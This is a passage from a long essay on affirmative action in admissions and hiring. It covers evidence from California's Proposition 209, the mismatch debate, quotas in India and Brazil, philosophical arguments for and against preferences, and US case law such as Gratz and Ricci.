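The ban also discouraged applications. About 250 fewer Black and 900 fewer Hispanic students applied to the university each year, and almost 80% of those deterred would probably have been admitted to at least one campus.

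These results contradict Lam's long-run prediction, since the group did not do better without the preference. Minority admissions fell sharply as soon as the preference ended, so it was still needed to maintain them after more than thirty years. This bears on Coate and Loury's hope that a temporary preference can bring permanent gains. The study cannot show whether the preference had raised or lowered how hard minority pupils worked at school.

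The wage results are less certain than the enrolment results. Minority applicants' wages were already falling relative to others' before the ban. Bleemer corrected for this by ranking each person among college-educated Californians of the same ethnicity, and still found a drop of about one percentile, or roughly $1,900 a year. The drop was concentrated among Hispanic applicants. Black applicants lost as much in university quality, but Bleemer found no evidence that their wages fell. That estimate is imprecise because there were fewer Black applicants.

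Bleemer also examined what the ban did for applicants whom the preference had displaced. In 1996 and 1997, Berkeley guaranteed admission to White and Asian applicants whose index was above a certain level and admitted about half of those just below it. Applicants just above and just below that level were almost identical, so a difference in their later outcomes would measure the value of getting into Berkeley. Bleemer found that the two groups had similar degrees and wages, because the rejected applicants went to other good universities. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out some benefit from admission, but they suggest that the places were worth more to the minority students who lost them than to the students who gained them.

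### The mismatch hypothesis

The mismatch hypothesis holds that beneficiaries of a preference do worse than they would have done at a less selective university, where their classmates' preparation would be closer to their own. Arcidiacono and Lovenheim (2016), in *Affirmative Action and the Quality-Fit Trade-Off*, weigh this problem of fit against university quality. A more selective university may offer better teaching and connections but suit a less prepared student badly. A preference helps if the gain in quality outweighs the loss in fit, so the balance can differ between students and between fields of study.

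The best support for mismatch comes from the same California ban. *Affirmative action and university fit*, by Peter Arcidiacono and colleagues, found that the graduation rate of minority students in the University of California rose by 4.35 percentage points after Proposition 209. It also found that some campuses are better at graduating well-prepared students and others at graduating less-prepared ones, and that the ban sorted minority students more efficiently among them. In the preferred estimate, this sorting explains 18% of the rise, or about 0.8 percentage points.

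Most of the rise therefore has other causes, including a change in who enrolled. Suppose a university has 100 minority students, of whom 70 graduate. It then stops admitting 20 of them, 8 of whom would have graduated. Its graduation rate rises from 70% to 77.5%, although no student has done better and the 20 it turned away may have done worse. Bleemer avoids this problem by following applicants wherever they go, and reports that the gain found in the earlier research disappears when exact grades and test scores replace its coarse data.

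Richard Sander, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a leading advocate of the hypothesis, rejects Bleemer's account. In the College Fix article *UC study claims affirmative action ban hurt minorities but won't release data*, he points out that within a couple of years the university had more minority students than before the ban. He adds that the number of minority graduates in science and related fields nearly tripled by 2014, and that these fields' share of minority degrees rose by almost a third.

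These totals are not enough to answer the question, because they would also rise if more minority pupils finished high school, or if science became more popular with everyone. Bleemer's comparison with similar applicants is designed to remove the second kind of trend. The Civil Rights Project's *Fact Sheet on UC URM grad rates enrollment* similarly argues that Sander's rebuttal does not seriously engage with Bleemer's data or methods.

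Sander first made the argument about law schools in 2004, claiming that preferences reduced the number of new Black lawyers by about 8%. Chambers, Clydesdale and colleagues replied in *The Real Impact of Eliminating Affirmative Action in American Law Schools* that this projection relied on 2001 figures that no longer matched then-current trends. ABA Journal reports that Sander sees strong support for mismatch in a newer study of about 6,500 students at four law schools, while Sherod Thaxton, a faculty colleague, says the data do not support the claim.

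Affirmative action bans in several other states allow a broader test. Antman, Duncan and Lovenheim (2024), in *The Long-Run Impacts of Banning Affirmative Action in US Higher Education*, found that the bans widened racial and ethnic gaps in degrees and earnings among women. The effects on men were small or varied between states. In a summary, *Long run effects of affirmative action bans*, they report some evidence that Black men earned more and were more likely to work after a ban, as the mismatch hypothesis predicts.

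Taken at face value, the state results fit the idea of a balance better than either extreme view. Preferences seem to have helped Hispanic applicants in California and minority women across several states. Mismatch remains a possible explanation for Black men's results, but it does not describe beneficiaries in general.

### Enrolment since the 2023 ruling

The first classes admitted after the Supreme Court's 2023 decision entered in the autumn of 2024. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 5% of the class was Black, down from an average of 13% over the previous four classes. The share of Black students fell from 18% to 14% at Harvard but stayed at 14% at Yale and about 9% at Princeton.

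The declines spread the following year. Black students made up 11.5% of Harvard's entering class in 2025 and 5% of Princeton's. Changes in the share of Asian American students also varied by university. In 2024 the share rose from 40% to 47% at MIT, stayed at 37% at Harvard and fell from 30% to 24% at Yale.

These figures are hard to interpret, partly because some students do not state their race. At Harvard, the share who left the question blank rose from 4% to 8% in 2024. Suppose a class has 1,000 students, of whom 920 state their race and 129 of those are Black. The college reports a Black share of 14%. The true share could be anywhere from 12.9%, if none of the other 80 students is Black, to 20.9%, if all of them are. Neither extreme is likely, but a change of one or two percentage points between years may only reflect a change in who answered.

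Enrolment depends on who applies and who accepts an offer, as well as on whom the college admits. Some colleges changed other rules at about the same time, such as whether applicants must submit test scores. A drop at one college may also mean that students enrolled elsewhere instead, as they did in California, so figures for a few famous universities cannot show what happened to Black students as a whole.

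The falls at MIT, Harvard and Princeton are in the direction that Lee, Harvey and colleagues predicted when they removed race from the inputs to a simulated ranking, though their simulation covered a different university. The figures cannot yet be used to test mismatch, because most students who entered in 2024 will not graduate until 2028.

### Reserved places in India and Brazil

US colleges rarely publish how much weight they gave to race, whereas in much of India's and Brazil's public higher education, applicants take an exam and software fills the places by published rules, including quotas. India reserves places for historically excluded castes and tribes, among others. A Brazilian law of 2012 reserves half the places at federal universities for pupils from state schools, with shares within that half for low-income, Black, mixed-race and Indigenous applicants.

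The number of reserved places does not settle who gets in, because the order in which the software fills them also matters. Suppose that a course has four places, two of them reserved, and the applicants are:

| Applicant | Score | Eligible for a reserved place? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95 | No |
| Bela | 93 | Yes |
| Caio | 90 | No |
| Davi | 88 | No |
| Eva | 80 | Yes |
| Fabio | 75 | Yes |

On scores alone, Ana, Bela, Caio and Davi would get in. If the software fills the reserved places first, Bela and Eva get them, and Ana and Caio get the open places. If it fills the open places first, the two best scorers, Ana and Bela, get those, and Eva and Fabio get the reserved places. Changing only the order replaces Caio with Fabio, who scored 15 points lower.

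Filling the open places first lets members of the reserved group win them without using up reserved places, so the reservation adds to what the group would have won anyway. Filling the reserved places first makes the reservation a minimum, which has no effect if the group would have reached that number without it.

The difference is large in the earlier pool of 100,000 applicants for 50,000 places. Suppose the university reserves a third of the places for the disadvantaged group, which makes up a third of the applicants. Filling the reserved places first has the same result as a ten-point bonus. Filling the open places first admits about 4,100 more members of the group and is equivalent to a bonus of nearly 15 points. Under Zhang and Bareinboim's definition, that is reverse discrimination, because the bonus exceeds the ten-point gap. Changing the order in which a program fills the places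 can therefore turn a policy into reverse discrimination under this definition, even if the published quota stays the same.

India fills the open places first. Brazil originally made applicants choose in advance whether to compete for open or reserved places, which could exclude someone who had outscored an admitted applicant. Suppose a course has two open places and one reserved place. Two eligible applicants with scores of 90 and 80 choose the reserved place, and the open places go to people with 85 and 75. The applicant with 80 is rejected but would have won an open place by competing for one. Since a reform in 2023, applicants in Brazil have competed for the open places first and for the reserved ones only if they miss out.

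Bleemer cites two studies of caste-based reservation at Indian universities. One found that it improved the targeted students' grades and the other that it improved their wages, although these students had entered with much lower exam scores than their classmates. Both findings count against the mismatch hypothesis.

In the wage study, Marianne Bertrand, Rema Hanna and Sendhil Mullainathan (2010) also estimated that a displaced upper-caste applicant on the margin of admission to an engineering college would have gained nearly twice as much in earnings as the lower-caste applicant who took the place. The policy thus moved income towards poorer families but reduced the total. In Bleemer's Berkeley data, the displaced applicants seem to have lost little. This may be because a rejected Berkeley applicant could go to another strong university, while an Indian applicant who missed an engineering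 college may have had no comparable option.

Evidence from Brazil bears on Coate and Loury's worry about incentives. *Redistribution Without Distortion* (2019), by Fernanda Estevan, Thomas Gall and Louis-Philippe Morin, cited in *Affirmative Action and Pre-College Human Capital*, studies a large Brazilian university that added points to the exam scores of applicants from state schools. The bonus moved places from richer to poorer applicants, and the economists found no sign that either group changed how hard it prepared for the exam. In a patronizing equilibrium, the favoured group would prepare less. A modest bonus on a competitive exam may avoid this because favoured applicants still have to outscore many others to get in, whereas the employers in Coate and Loury's example promote people who fail.

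## Ethical arguments for and against preference

Evidence about who gains and loses from a preference cannot settle whether it wrongs those who lose. Philosophers took up that question in the early 1970s, after the US government told universities with federal contracts to set hiring goals for women and minorities. Many of the arguments can be tested by imagining two applicants for a single place.

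Nora belongs to the disadvantaged group and scored 65 on the admissions test. Mark belongs to the other group and scored 69. On scores alone, Mark gets the place. With the ten-point bonus, Nora's final score is 75 and she gets it.

If the test understates the preparation of Nora's group by ten points, her true preparation is 75. Someone who thinks the best-prepared applicant should win would then choose her, though they might have misgivings about using her group to estimate her preparation. The harder cases are those in which the test is accurate and Mark is better prepared, whether or not injustice caused the gap between the groups.

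### Compensation for past wrongs

Judith Jarvis Thomson defended preferential hiring in 1973 as a way to make amends to women and Black people, whom universities had long shut out. She argued that justice, or at least common decency, required some redress. She confined her defence to equally qualified candidates, though she suggested it could go further. Her argument therefore supports choosing Nora if both applicants scored 69, but it would have to be extended to support choosing her at 65. The philosopher Michael Philips likewise describes several forms of preferential hiring that do not lead to less qualified staff.

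The best-known objection to preference is that its benefits and burdens fall on the wrong people. An applicant strong enough to compete for the place has probably suffered less than most of her group, and the young man who loses it to her is among the people least likely to have caused the harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Affirmative Action* (2001), Robert Simon, George Sher and Alan Goldman all made this objection in the 1970s.

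Carl Cohen, in *Race Preference Is Morally Wrong*, argues that redress is owed to people who were injured, and that skin colour is a poor guide to who they are. The University of Texas defended its racial preference as a remedy for harm done by the state's public schools, yet it gave preference to Black applicants who had never attended them and none to poor White applicants from equally bad schools.

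How often a group preference favours the wrong person depends on how common disadvantage is in each group. Suppose that 80% of the children in Nora's group and 20% of those in Mark's went to underfunded schools. If we draw one child from each group at random, the chance that only Nora's school was underfunded is 64%, and the chance that only Mark's was is 4%. Among applicants strong enough to be near the cut-off, the shares might be 40% and 20%. The chances are then 32% and 12%, and in the remaining 56% of pairs both applicants went to the same kind of school.

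Defenders of compensation dispute both parts of the objection. Bernard Boxill, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Affirmative Action* summarize, holds that racial injustice has wronged Black people of every class, so the people who receive preference very closely match those who deserve compensation. He also argues that benefiting from an injustice is enough to make someone liable for it. Mary Anne Warren argued similarly that a man who loses a job to a preference for women has very likely gained from sexism elsewhere in his life, or will.

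James Rachels argued that some White applicants have better qualifications only through luck, because they did not face the obstacles that Black applicants faced. He conceded that a preference might still be unjust to some White applicants, but thought that having no preference would be unjust to Black applicants. Sher answered that a preference meant to cancel unfair advantages should vary with each applicant's background.

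Boxill's claim of a close match is empirical, and the school figures show how it could fail among strong applicants. A bonus for attending an underfunded school would avoid that problem. In the causal graph, it would add an arrow to the decision D from the school, which lies between the protected attribute A and preparation W, instead of from A. But the bonus would miss any harm that reached Nora by other routes, such as discrimination against her parents. Compensation is therefore a better argument for correcting recorded disadvantages than for giving a whole group the same ten points.

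### Is the place owed to the best qualified?

Mark could accept all this and still say that he earned the place. Thomas Nagel replied to that complaint in *Equal Treatment and Compensatory Discrimination* (1973), a later version of which is online as *The Policy of Preference* (2013). He argues that justice does not require preferences, but that they do no serious wrong either, because the system they alter was already unfair for reasons unrelated to race or sex. The system ties rewards to credentials, which Nagel thinks is indefensible. Mark's four extra points may make him the better student, but on this view they do not entitle him to the income and status that come with the place.

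Mulligan takes the opposite view, that a just society distributes social goods strictly on merit, once everyone has an equal opportunity. So if Nora's schools were unjustly poor, even a strict meritocrat has grounds to doubt that the selection was fair, although it does not follow that she should be selected.

Nagel's argument also does not explain why a penalty is worse than a bonus. If no applicant has a strong claim to the place, a university that subtracted ten points from Nora's score would not violate such a claim either.

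Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, tried to supply this in The New York Review of Books in 1976. He discussed DeFunis, a White applicant whom the University of Washington's law school had rejected. The school screened most applicants by a predicted average, calculated from college grades and test scores, while a special committee read minority applications. The school conceded that it would have accepted any minority applicant with DeFunis's predicted average.

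Dworkin distinguishes the right to equal treatment, meaning the same share of something, such as one vote each, from the right to treatment as an equal, meaning the same concern and respect. A parent with one dose of medicine who tosses a coin between a dying child and a child with mild discomfort does not show them equal concern. Dworkin argues that applicants for university places have a right to equal concern but not to an equal share. A rejected applicant such as Mark can insist that the university take his loss seriously, but not that it admit him or judge him by intelligence alone. Universities use test scores because society benefits from able graduates, and they may weigh other benefits too.

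A good cause does not justify every disadvantage a policy imposes. Dworkin imagines a law school that picks a few middle-class students by lot and charges them double tuition to pay for scholarships. This is unfair because everyone who could afford higher fees could have shared the cost. A policy is justified only if its gain outweighs the disadvantage it imposes and no policy without a comparable disadvantage could be expected to bring roughly the same gain.

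Mark could use that condition to argue against the bonus. A university can't divide one place between two people, but it could spread the burden by adding places or paying for tutoring out of general funds. If those measures worked as well as the bonus, the bonus would fail Dworkin's test. Minority enrolment at California's most selective campuses fell after the state banned preferences, which suggests that the university had no equally effective substitute ready.

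*Justice and Reverse Discrimination* (Goldman, 1979) uses a contractual model of ethics, in which the right rules are those that rational people would agree to. Goldman thinks they would agree to give jobs to the most competent, which rewards effort and benefits everyone. But this rule depends on a right to equal opportunity. Where opportunities are unequal, applying it may compound the injustice, so Goldman allows short-term exceptions that make later competition fairer.

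On that account, it is permissible to choose Nora if doing so helps equalize opportunity for later applicants. California is an awkward case for this view because preference was still needed there after more than thirty years.

### Does a preference repeat the original wrong?

In 1973 Lisa Newton argued that reverse discrimination "violates the public equality which defines citizenship", just as segregation did. A year later Virginia Black argued that hiring one person because of colour means not hiring another because of colour. On this view, turning Mark away for his race is wrong for the same reason that it was wrong to turn Nora's grandmother away for hers. Cohen holds that it is always wrong to give a group an advantage for physical characteristics that are irrelevant to the benefit.

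Much then depends on what makes a characteristic relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that age and disability matter to public policies because of what those policies are for, such as keeping people who can no longer work out of poverty. If a university has good reason to become less uniformly White, race is relevant to that purpose. This argument satisfies Cohen's principle as he words it, but segregationists also have purposes, so a defender of preference must show why some purposes do not count.

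Dworkin addresses this problem by comparing DeFunis with Sweatt, a Black man whom the University of Texas law school refused in 1945. He rejects the common answer that exclusion insulted Sweatt but not DeFunis. People may feel insulted by a fair intelligence test, and DeFunis may well have felt insulted too. The difference between the cases must lie in the reasons for each policy.

Suppose Texas had argued that White lawyers would do more for its economy because commercial clients would leave any firm that hired a Black lawyer. The calculation might have been accurate, but it depends on what Dworkin calls external preferences, which are preferences about what other people should get rather than what one wants for oneself. Counting them lets the clients' contempt for Sweatt weigh against him, so he is not treated as an equal. Favoring Nora need not depend on anyone's contempt for Mark. It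 can rest on the claim that a more equal society is more just, even if most citizens would prefer an unequal one.

In a letter replying to The New York Review of Books, the lawyer Michael Winger objected that arguments for welfare or charity also depend on external preferences. Dworkin's original essay contains a partial answer, because an argument from justice does not count preferences at all. Winger also preferred that courts hold to the plain principle that all racial discrimination is wrong, rather than follow a subtle theory and go astray. This point is harder to dismiss, because Dworkin's own example of Harvard's president Lowell, who defended a limit on Jewish students as a way to produce well-rounded leaders, shows how easily an exclusion can look like public service.

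Newton and Cohen object to any arrow from A to D, whatever its sign, while Dworkin objects only to arrows that rest on certain reasons. Measuring the arrow therefore cannot settle their disagreement. Dworkin better explains why segregation was wrong, but a ban on all racial preferences may still be the safer rule for officials whose reasons nobody can check.

### Integration

Elizabeth Anderson's *The Imperative of Integration* (2010) gives a forward-looking defense of preference. In her integrative model, preference aims to dismantle the continuing causes of racial injustice. She defines merit as any characteristic that enables a person to advance an institution's proper mission by performing a role in it. If a university's mission includes bringing segregated groups together, Nora's ability to contribute to that is part of her merit.

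Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, draws on Anderson's work to explain why inequality is especially harmful when it follows race. Stereotypes can confirm themselves, as in Coate and Loury's model. Friends, neighbours and relatives tend to share a race, so one person's setback reduces contacts and opportunities for others of the same race. Stigma leads the public to accept the result as normal. In a causal model, these mechanisms are arrows from today's decisions to the next generation's preparation.

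Eidelson argues that the reason to reduce the gap would be just as strong if the gap had arisen innocently and did the same damage, so the argument for Nora covers an accurate test with or without past injustice. Even a selector who knew exactly which applicants would perform best would reproduce the pattern. Imperfect predictions make it worse, because strong members of a disadvantaged group tend to resemble previous high performers less than other strong applicants do.

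On this argument, Nora gets the place because her success would help to change the pattern, not because she is owed it. Mark may be just as badly off and get nothing. Eidelson accepts this, and also that the argument fails if the preference does not reduce the inequality. For example, a loan that ends in foreclosure may widen the gap it was meant to close.

Tommie Shelby, whom Eidelson cites, doubts that integration reliably brings the promised benefits. The California and multi-state studies found that minority applicants and women lost degrees or earnings when preferences ended, which supports part of the promise, but the studies did not measure stereotypes or friendships. Integration is the best argument for a preference based on group membership itself, and also the one that depends most on evidence.

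### The duty not to compound an injustice

The university could object that it did not run Nora's school, but Deborah Hellman thinks this does not settle the matter. Her *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2017) starts from a 1969 case about a paper company whose seniority system kept Black workers out of better-paid jobs. The court held that the system carried earlier discrimination into the present.

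In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) generalizes the idea. Someone compounds an injustice by taking it, or its immediate results, as a reason to act in a way that worsens or further entrenches it. Hellman's plainest example is a life insurer that charges a victim of domestic abuse more because she is more likely to be killed. The price accurately reflects her risk, but it adds a financial loss to the violence.

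In another example, the state underfunded Aliyah's school, so she lacks the skills that employers want. An employer who rejects her for poor skills bears some responsibility, though less than the state, because the employer chose the criteria and knew that schooling was unequal.

Hellman also distinguishes injustice that makes data inaccurate, such as biased performance reviews, from injustice whose effects appear in accurate data, such as a real lack of skills. The first corresponds to the biased test and the second to the unjust preparation gap. Better data can correct only the biased test, so the duty matters most where the test is accurate.

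If Nora's 65 reflects an underfunded school, a university that rejects her for that score compounds the injustice. Hellman treats this as a reason against rejecting her that other reasons can outweigh. It might decide the matter when four points separate the applicants but not when thirty do. The reason depends on the applicant's own history rather than their group, so it counts for Mark if his school was the underfunded one. Hellman's duty to avoid compounding injustice gives more direct support for asking about schools than for adding points for race.

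Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust* that a disadvantage from a neutral criterion is not unjust if the overall distribution of benefits and burdens is just. He adds that group averages ignore how individuals fare. The first point does little to help the university if unjust schooling has shaped Nora's life as a whole. The second applies to a uniform bonus, but Hellman's duty already requires looking at individuals.

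Eidelson's moral objection is that if the gap arose innocently, Hellman's duty gives the university no reason to help Nora, however much damage the gap causes. Someone must therefore make a moral choice between judging the decision by the wrong that Nora suffered and judging it by its effects on society. That choice can change which of the two applicants gets the place.

### Evidence that depends on injustice

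Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, think Hellman's account counts too many practices as wrong. They compare two programs that direct police patrols. One predicts crime from past records, and the other detects crimes in progress using cameras spread evenly over a city. Both send more police to minority neighbourhoods, and both may compound injustice in Hellman's sense, yet the predictive program seems less fair. Loi and colleagues attribute this to the evidence each program uses. Past crime records are informative largely because segregation and poverty concentrated crime in certain places, whereas cameras would record crimes in any society.

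Their test has four steps:

1. Identify the mechanism that makes the evidence informative about the outcome.
2. Decide whether that mechanism is part of a structural injustice.
3. If it is, imagine a similar world without the injustice and consider whether the evidence would still be informative.
4. If it would, the evidence passes. Otherwise it fails.

When evidence is unreliable, it calls for caution in punitive uses, because these impose burdens, but gives an added reason for supportive uses, such as better street lighting in a neighbourhood with many recorded crimes.

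The 2025 paper covers policing, healthcare and credit. Applied to university admissions, and assuming that the preparation gap is unjust, its test gives these results:

| Evidence | Why it predicts first-year marks | Without the injustice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | People who have learned more do better | Still informative | Passes |
| Postcode | Segregation puts poor schools in certain areas | Much less informative | Fails |
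| Group membership | Schools served one group worse | Uninformative | Fails |

The test concerns what the evidence would mean in a just world, so it does not matter that Nora would have had a different score there. Loi and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which diabetes makes a drug less effective and poverty caused by injustice makes diabetes more common. A doctor may still use diabetes to predict how well the drug will work, because the biology would be the same in a just society. By this reasoning, the university may use Nora's accurate score even if an unjust school caused it. Hellman would still count the injustice as a reason against rejecting her.

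The test also distinguishes a penalty for Nora's group from a bonus. Marking her down because of her group would be a burdensome use of evidence and would fail the test, while using her group membership to offer her help would be a supportive use. This distinction fills the gap in Nagel's argument better than an appeal to good intentions does.

However, the distinction is weaker when candidates compete for a single place, because supporting Nora means rejecting Mark, and the same evidence that helps her burdens him. The test fits outreach and tutoring more easily than a bonus on the final score.

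Nobody can observe a world without the injustice, but Loi and colleagues reply that people can often judge with reasonable confidence what it would be like. In their examples, a postcode would probably predict little about creditworthiness without segregation, while a witness could still recognize a suspect. They also claim an advantage over counterfactual fairness, because their test removes an unjust process without requiring anyone to imagine Nora with a different race. That avoids part of Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection, but not the dispute about the arrow from A to W. An observer who sees no injustice in the schools has nothing to remove, so group membership passes the test.

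### Stigma and reliance

Some critics say that preferences harm the people they are meant to help, by reinforcing a sense of inferiority or encouraging others to doubt them. Dworkin said this was a complex empirical question, too early to answer, and denied that the objection showed a violation of rights. *Affirmative Action in Higher Education* (2006), an essay in the Nebraska Law Review, calls his defence inadequate, partly because of how it treats insult and psychological harm.

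The doubt can fall on people who did not need the preference. In the earlier pool of 100,000 applicants, about half of the disadvantaged students admitted with a ten-point bonus would have got in without it, but classmates cannot tell which ones. But Eidelson's account implies that a group's absence from good universities also feeds stereotypes, so ending a preference may replace one stigma with another. Which stigma is worse is a factual question, and the evidence on mismatch is relevant to only part of it, because students who graduate may still have been doubted.

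People may also come to rely on a preference. Coate and Loury showed how this could weaken the incentive to train, though the Brazilian bonus had no visible effect on how hard applicants prepared. Mark may have relied on the rules too, if he spent years studying for a test he expected to decide admission. Such reliance is a good reason for the university to announce the bonus well in advance, but only weakly supports never changing the rules.

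### Which disputes evidence could settle

| Disagreement | Place in the graph | What evidence could show | What remains moral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the path through preparation unjust? | A → W | How much of the gap runs through school funding or segregation | Whether those conditions wronged anyone |
| Must the university answer for it? | X → D | Whether its criteria add to the earlier harm | Whether using the results of another's wrong makes it partly responsible |
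| Is the place owed to the best qualified? | W → Y and D → Y | Who would do better, and who would gain more from the place | Whether doing better creates a claim |
| May race count at all? | A → D | Effects on stereotypes, stigma and later opportunity | Whether a good purpose can justify the arrow |
| Who may bear the cost? | Outside the graph | Who loses a place, and what they lose | Whether an innocent person may be asked to pay |

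The graph does not cover the last disagreement because it describes only one applicant, and a bonus for Nora also changes the decision about Mark. The contrast between Berkeley and the Indian engineering colleges suggests that facts can narrow this disagreement. If Mark can attend another good university, the burden on him is smaller, but Cohen would still say that the university that rejected him wronged him.

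### What automation changes

Selection committees can favour a group without deciding by how much, but a program that adds points needs a number, and somebody must be able to justify it. An argument from compensation would require an estimate of the injury, and an argument from integration would require evidence that, for example, ten points do more good than five. Zhang and Bareinboim's limit, under which the preference may not exceed the gap, suits an argument for offsetting disadvantage. It has no obvious place in Eidelson's argument, which depends on the benefits of changing the pattern.

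Stating a preference as an explicit number is also more honest. Dworkin thought it would be "devious" for a law school to give certain minority applicants' test scores less weight, on the grounds that the tests measured them poorly, if it did so deliberately to reach the result it wanted anyway. The same objection applies to software that labels a preference as a correction for test bias. Correcting a test that demonstrably under-measures a group rests on a claim about accuracy, which can be checked against outcome data, and the label conceals the preference. A model that learns its preference from past decisions, like the one Lee and colleagues built, may contain a large preference that nobody has had to defend.

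A uniform bonus strengthens the objection that preference benefits the wrong people, because the physician's daughter and the child from the worst school get the same ten points. But software can adjust the bonus to each applicant's schooling, income and neighbourhood, as Sher wanted. This requires more personal data and, for every added variable, a separate judgment about which disadvantages are unjust.

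Software can also identify the applicants whom a preference displaces. In the pool of 100,000, about 33,300 applicants from the advantaged group are rejected when the bonus is applied. Only about 8,400 of them, including Mark with his score of 69, would have been admitted on scores alone. The other 24,900 may blame the preference, but they would have been rejected without it. A university that knows which applicants it displaced could offer some of them a place the following year and so spread the burden, as Dworkin's tuition example suggests it should.

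Justice William Brennan, in a 1978 opinion defending a medical school's reserved places, argued that the rejected White applicant had not suffered a "pervasive injury", because he would not meet the same treatment wherever he went. That is less certain when many employers buy the same scoring program, which weakens this defense of preference. A weight that leads one employer to reject Mark may lead the next to reject him too. A model that marks Nora down for the effects of her schooling can also do so at every firm that uses it.

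## How courts and regulators treat preference in scoring

If Nora gets the place through a ten-point bonus and Mark sues, the result depends on the country and on who made the selection. In the United States, the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause binds public universities, and Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 holds private universities that take federal money to the same standard. Title VII covers employers, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers lenders. In all these areas, lawyers argue about three designs: a bonus for group membership (the reversed edge), a correction for disadvantage that affected the score through schooling or other mediators (the blocked path), and a search for a model with a small gap between groups among models that never receive the protected attribute.

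### Twenty points for race

The University of Michigan's undergraduate college once scored applicants out of 150 and guaranteed a place to anyone with 100 points. Applicants from underrepresented minorities automatically received 20 points, as much as a full grade point in their high-school average. The best test scores earned 12 points and an outstanding essay earned 3. In *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the formula was unconstitutional, because the 20 points decided admission for virtually every minimally qualified minority applicant. On the same day, in *Grutter v. Bollinger*, it upheld the admissions policy of the university's law school, where staff read every file and gave race no fixed weight.

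The university argued that it received too many applications to read each file that way, but the Court replied that administrative difficulty does not make an unconstitutional system constitutional. This is a problem for scoring software, which institutions buy largely because they cannot read every file. A model that learns its preference from data has the same problem. Lee and colleagues' full ranking model contained no rule awarding 20 points, but it applied the same fixed function of race to everybody.

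Calling the points in *Gratz* a correction would not have made them lawful. A university that adds ten points to Nora's test score to offset the effect of her schools still adds them because of her group. *Gratz* did not concern formulas that leave race out of their inputs.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting in *Gratz*, preferred Michigan's open formula to reaching similar numbers through "winks, nods, and disguises". Dworkin had made a similar complaint about devious scoring. For twenty years after *Gratz*, universities could give racial preferences through vague judgments but not through a formula that anyone could check.

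### The ban on adjusting test scores

Congress set a clearer rule for employers in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. An employer may not adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Act ended race-norming, in which many public employment offices in the 1980s gave jobseekers a federal aptitude test and reported each result as a percentile within the person's own racial group. In the ten-point example, a 65 in the disadvantaged group and a 75 in the other are both at the 69th percentile of their group, so an employer would have seen the same result for both applicants.

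That wording covers most of the algorithms proposed for correcting scores. Rosenblatt and Witter's short programs, which turn a position within the group into the same position in the whole population, amount to race-norming. Wang and colleagues' correction adds points to one group and subtracts them from the other, and a group-specific threshold sets a different cut-off for each group. The ban makes no exception for adjustments that improve prediction. An employer who could prove that a test scores women ten points too low could not lawfully add the ten points back, and would have to redesign the test or give it less weight for everyone.

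Courts have allowed some borderline practices. Chicago grouped firefighters' promotion scores into bands and treated everyone within a band as equal. Judge Richard Posner upheld the bands in 2001, comparing them to letter grades, but added that drawing bands to make Black candidates' scores look higher would be illegal norming. The FBI required 30 push-ups of male trainees and 14 of female trainees, and a man who managed 29 sued. In 2016 an appeals court held that different numbers are lawful if they demand equal effort from men and women, given their physiological differences. Neither ruling supports adding points to knowledge test scores.

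Searching among blind models seems to fall outside the ban, because each model scores every applicant in the same way and nobody alters the result afterwards. It is less clear whether a model's rating of a résumé is an "employment related test", since the Act does not define the term. But a score that decides who gets an interview functions as a test, so an employer would be taking a risk by assuming that the ban does not cover it.

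### Preferences under a voluntary plan

The Supreme Court had earlier allowed some open preferences in employment. At Kaiser Aluminum's plant in Gramercy, Louisiana, five of the 273 skilled craft workers were Black, compared with 39% of the local workforce. Kaiser and the steelworkers' union reserved half the places in a training scheme for Black employees until the Black share of craft workers matched the Black share of the local workforce. Brian Weber, a White worker with more seniority than some of the Black trainees, sued and lost in *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979). The Court stressed that the plan opened jobs from which Black workers had long been shut out, that no White worker lost a job, that half the trainees were White and that the plan would end once the imbalance was eliminated.

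*Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987) is closer to the case of Nora and Mark. Paul Johnson scored 75 in an interview for the job of road dispatcher in Santa Clara County, California, and Diane Joyce scored 73. None of the agency's 238 skilled craft workers was a woman, and its plan let managers count sex as one factor among qualified candidates. Joyce got the job, and the Court upheld the choice by six votes to three.

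Zhang and Bareinboim use the gap that remains through other causal paths, such as test scores, to limit a preference. In *Johnson*, the Court looked instead at the gap between a group's share of the jobs and its share of the people who could do them, and it was judging a choice that managers made after the scoring. If software had added three points to Joyce's score before anyone looked, she would have got the same job, but the Civil Rights Act of 1991 would now forbid the added points. The Act left otherwise lawful affirmative action alone, so *Johnson* survived, but the preference it allows is hard to automate because the more mechanically a program uses sex to choose among qualified candidates, the more it resembles a forbidden adjustment.

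Neither case involved a correction to a test or a model that ignores sex. But if an employer with such a plan may weigh sex openly, choosing among models that ignore sex seems no worse.

### Throwing away a test

In 2003 New Haven, Connecticut, gave 118 firefighters written and oral exams for promotion. The pass rates were:

| Exam | White candidates | Black candidates | Hispanic candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
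| Lieutenant | 25 of 43 (58%) | 6 of 19 (32%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Captain | 16 of 25 (64%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

Federal guidelines treat a group's pass rate as a sign of disparate impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's. On New Haven's promotion exams for firefighters, the ratios for Black and Hispanic candidates ranged from 0.34 to 0.59, and the city could not have promoted any Black candidate to the positions then vacant. The city feared a lawsuit and discarded the results. Seventeen White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them five to four in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009).

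The Court held that an employer who discards results because of race commits disparate treatment unless it has a strong basis in evidence to believe it would lose a disparate-impact case. A gap in pass rates, however large, is not enough, because an employer can defend a job-related exam if nobody can point to an equally valid alternative. The same reasoning counts against any bonus or correction an employer adopts merely because it is worried about a gap.

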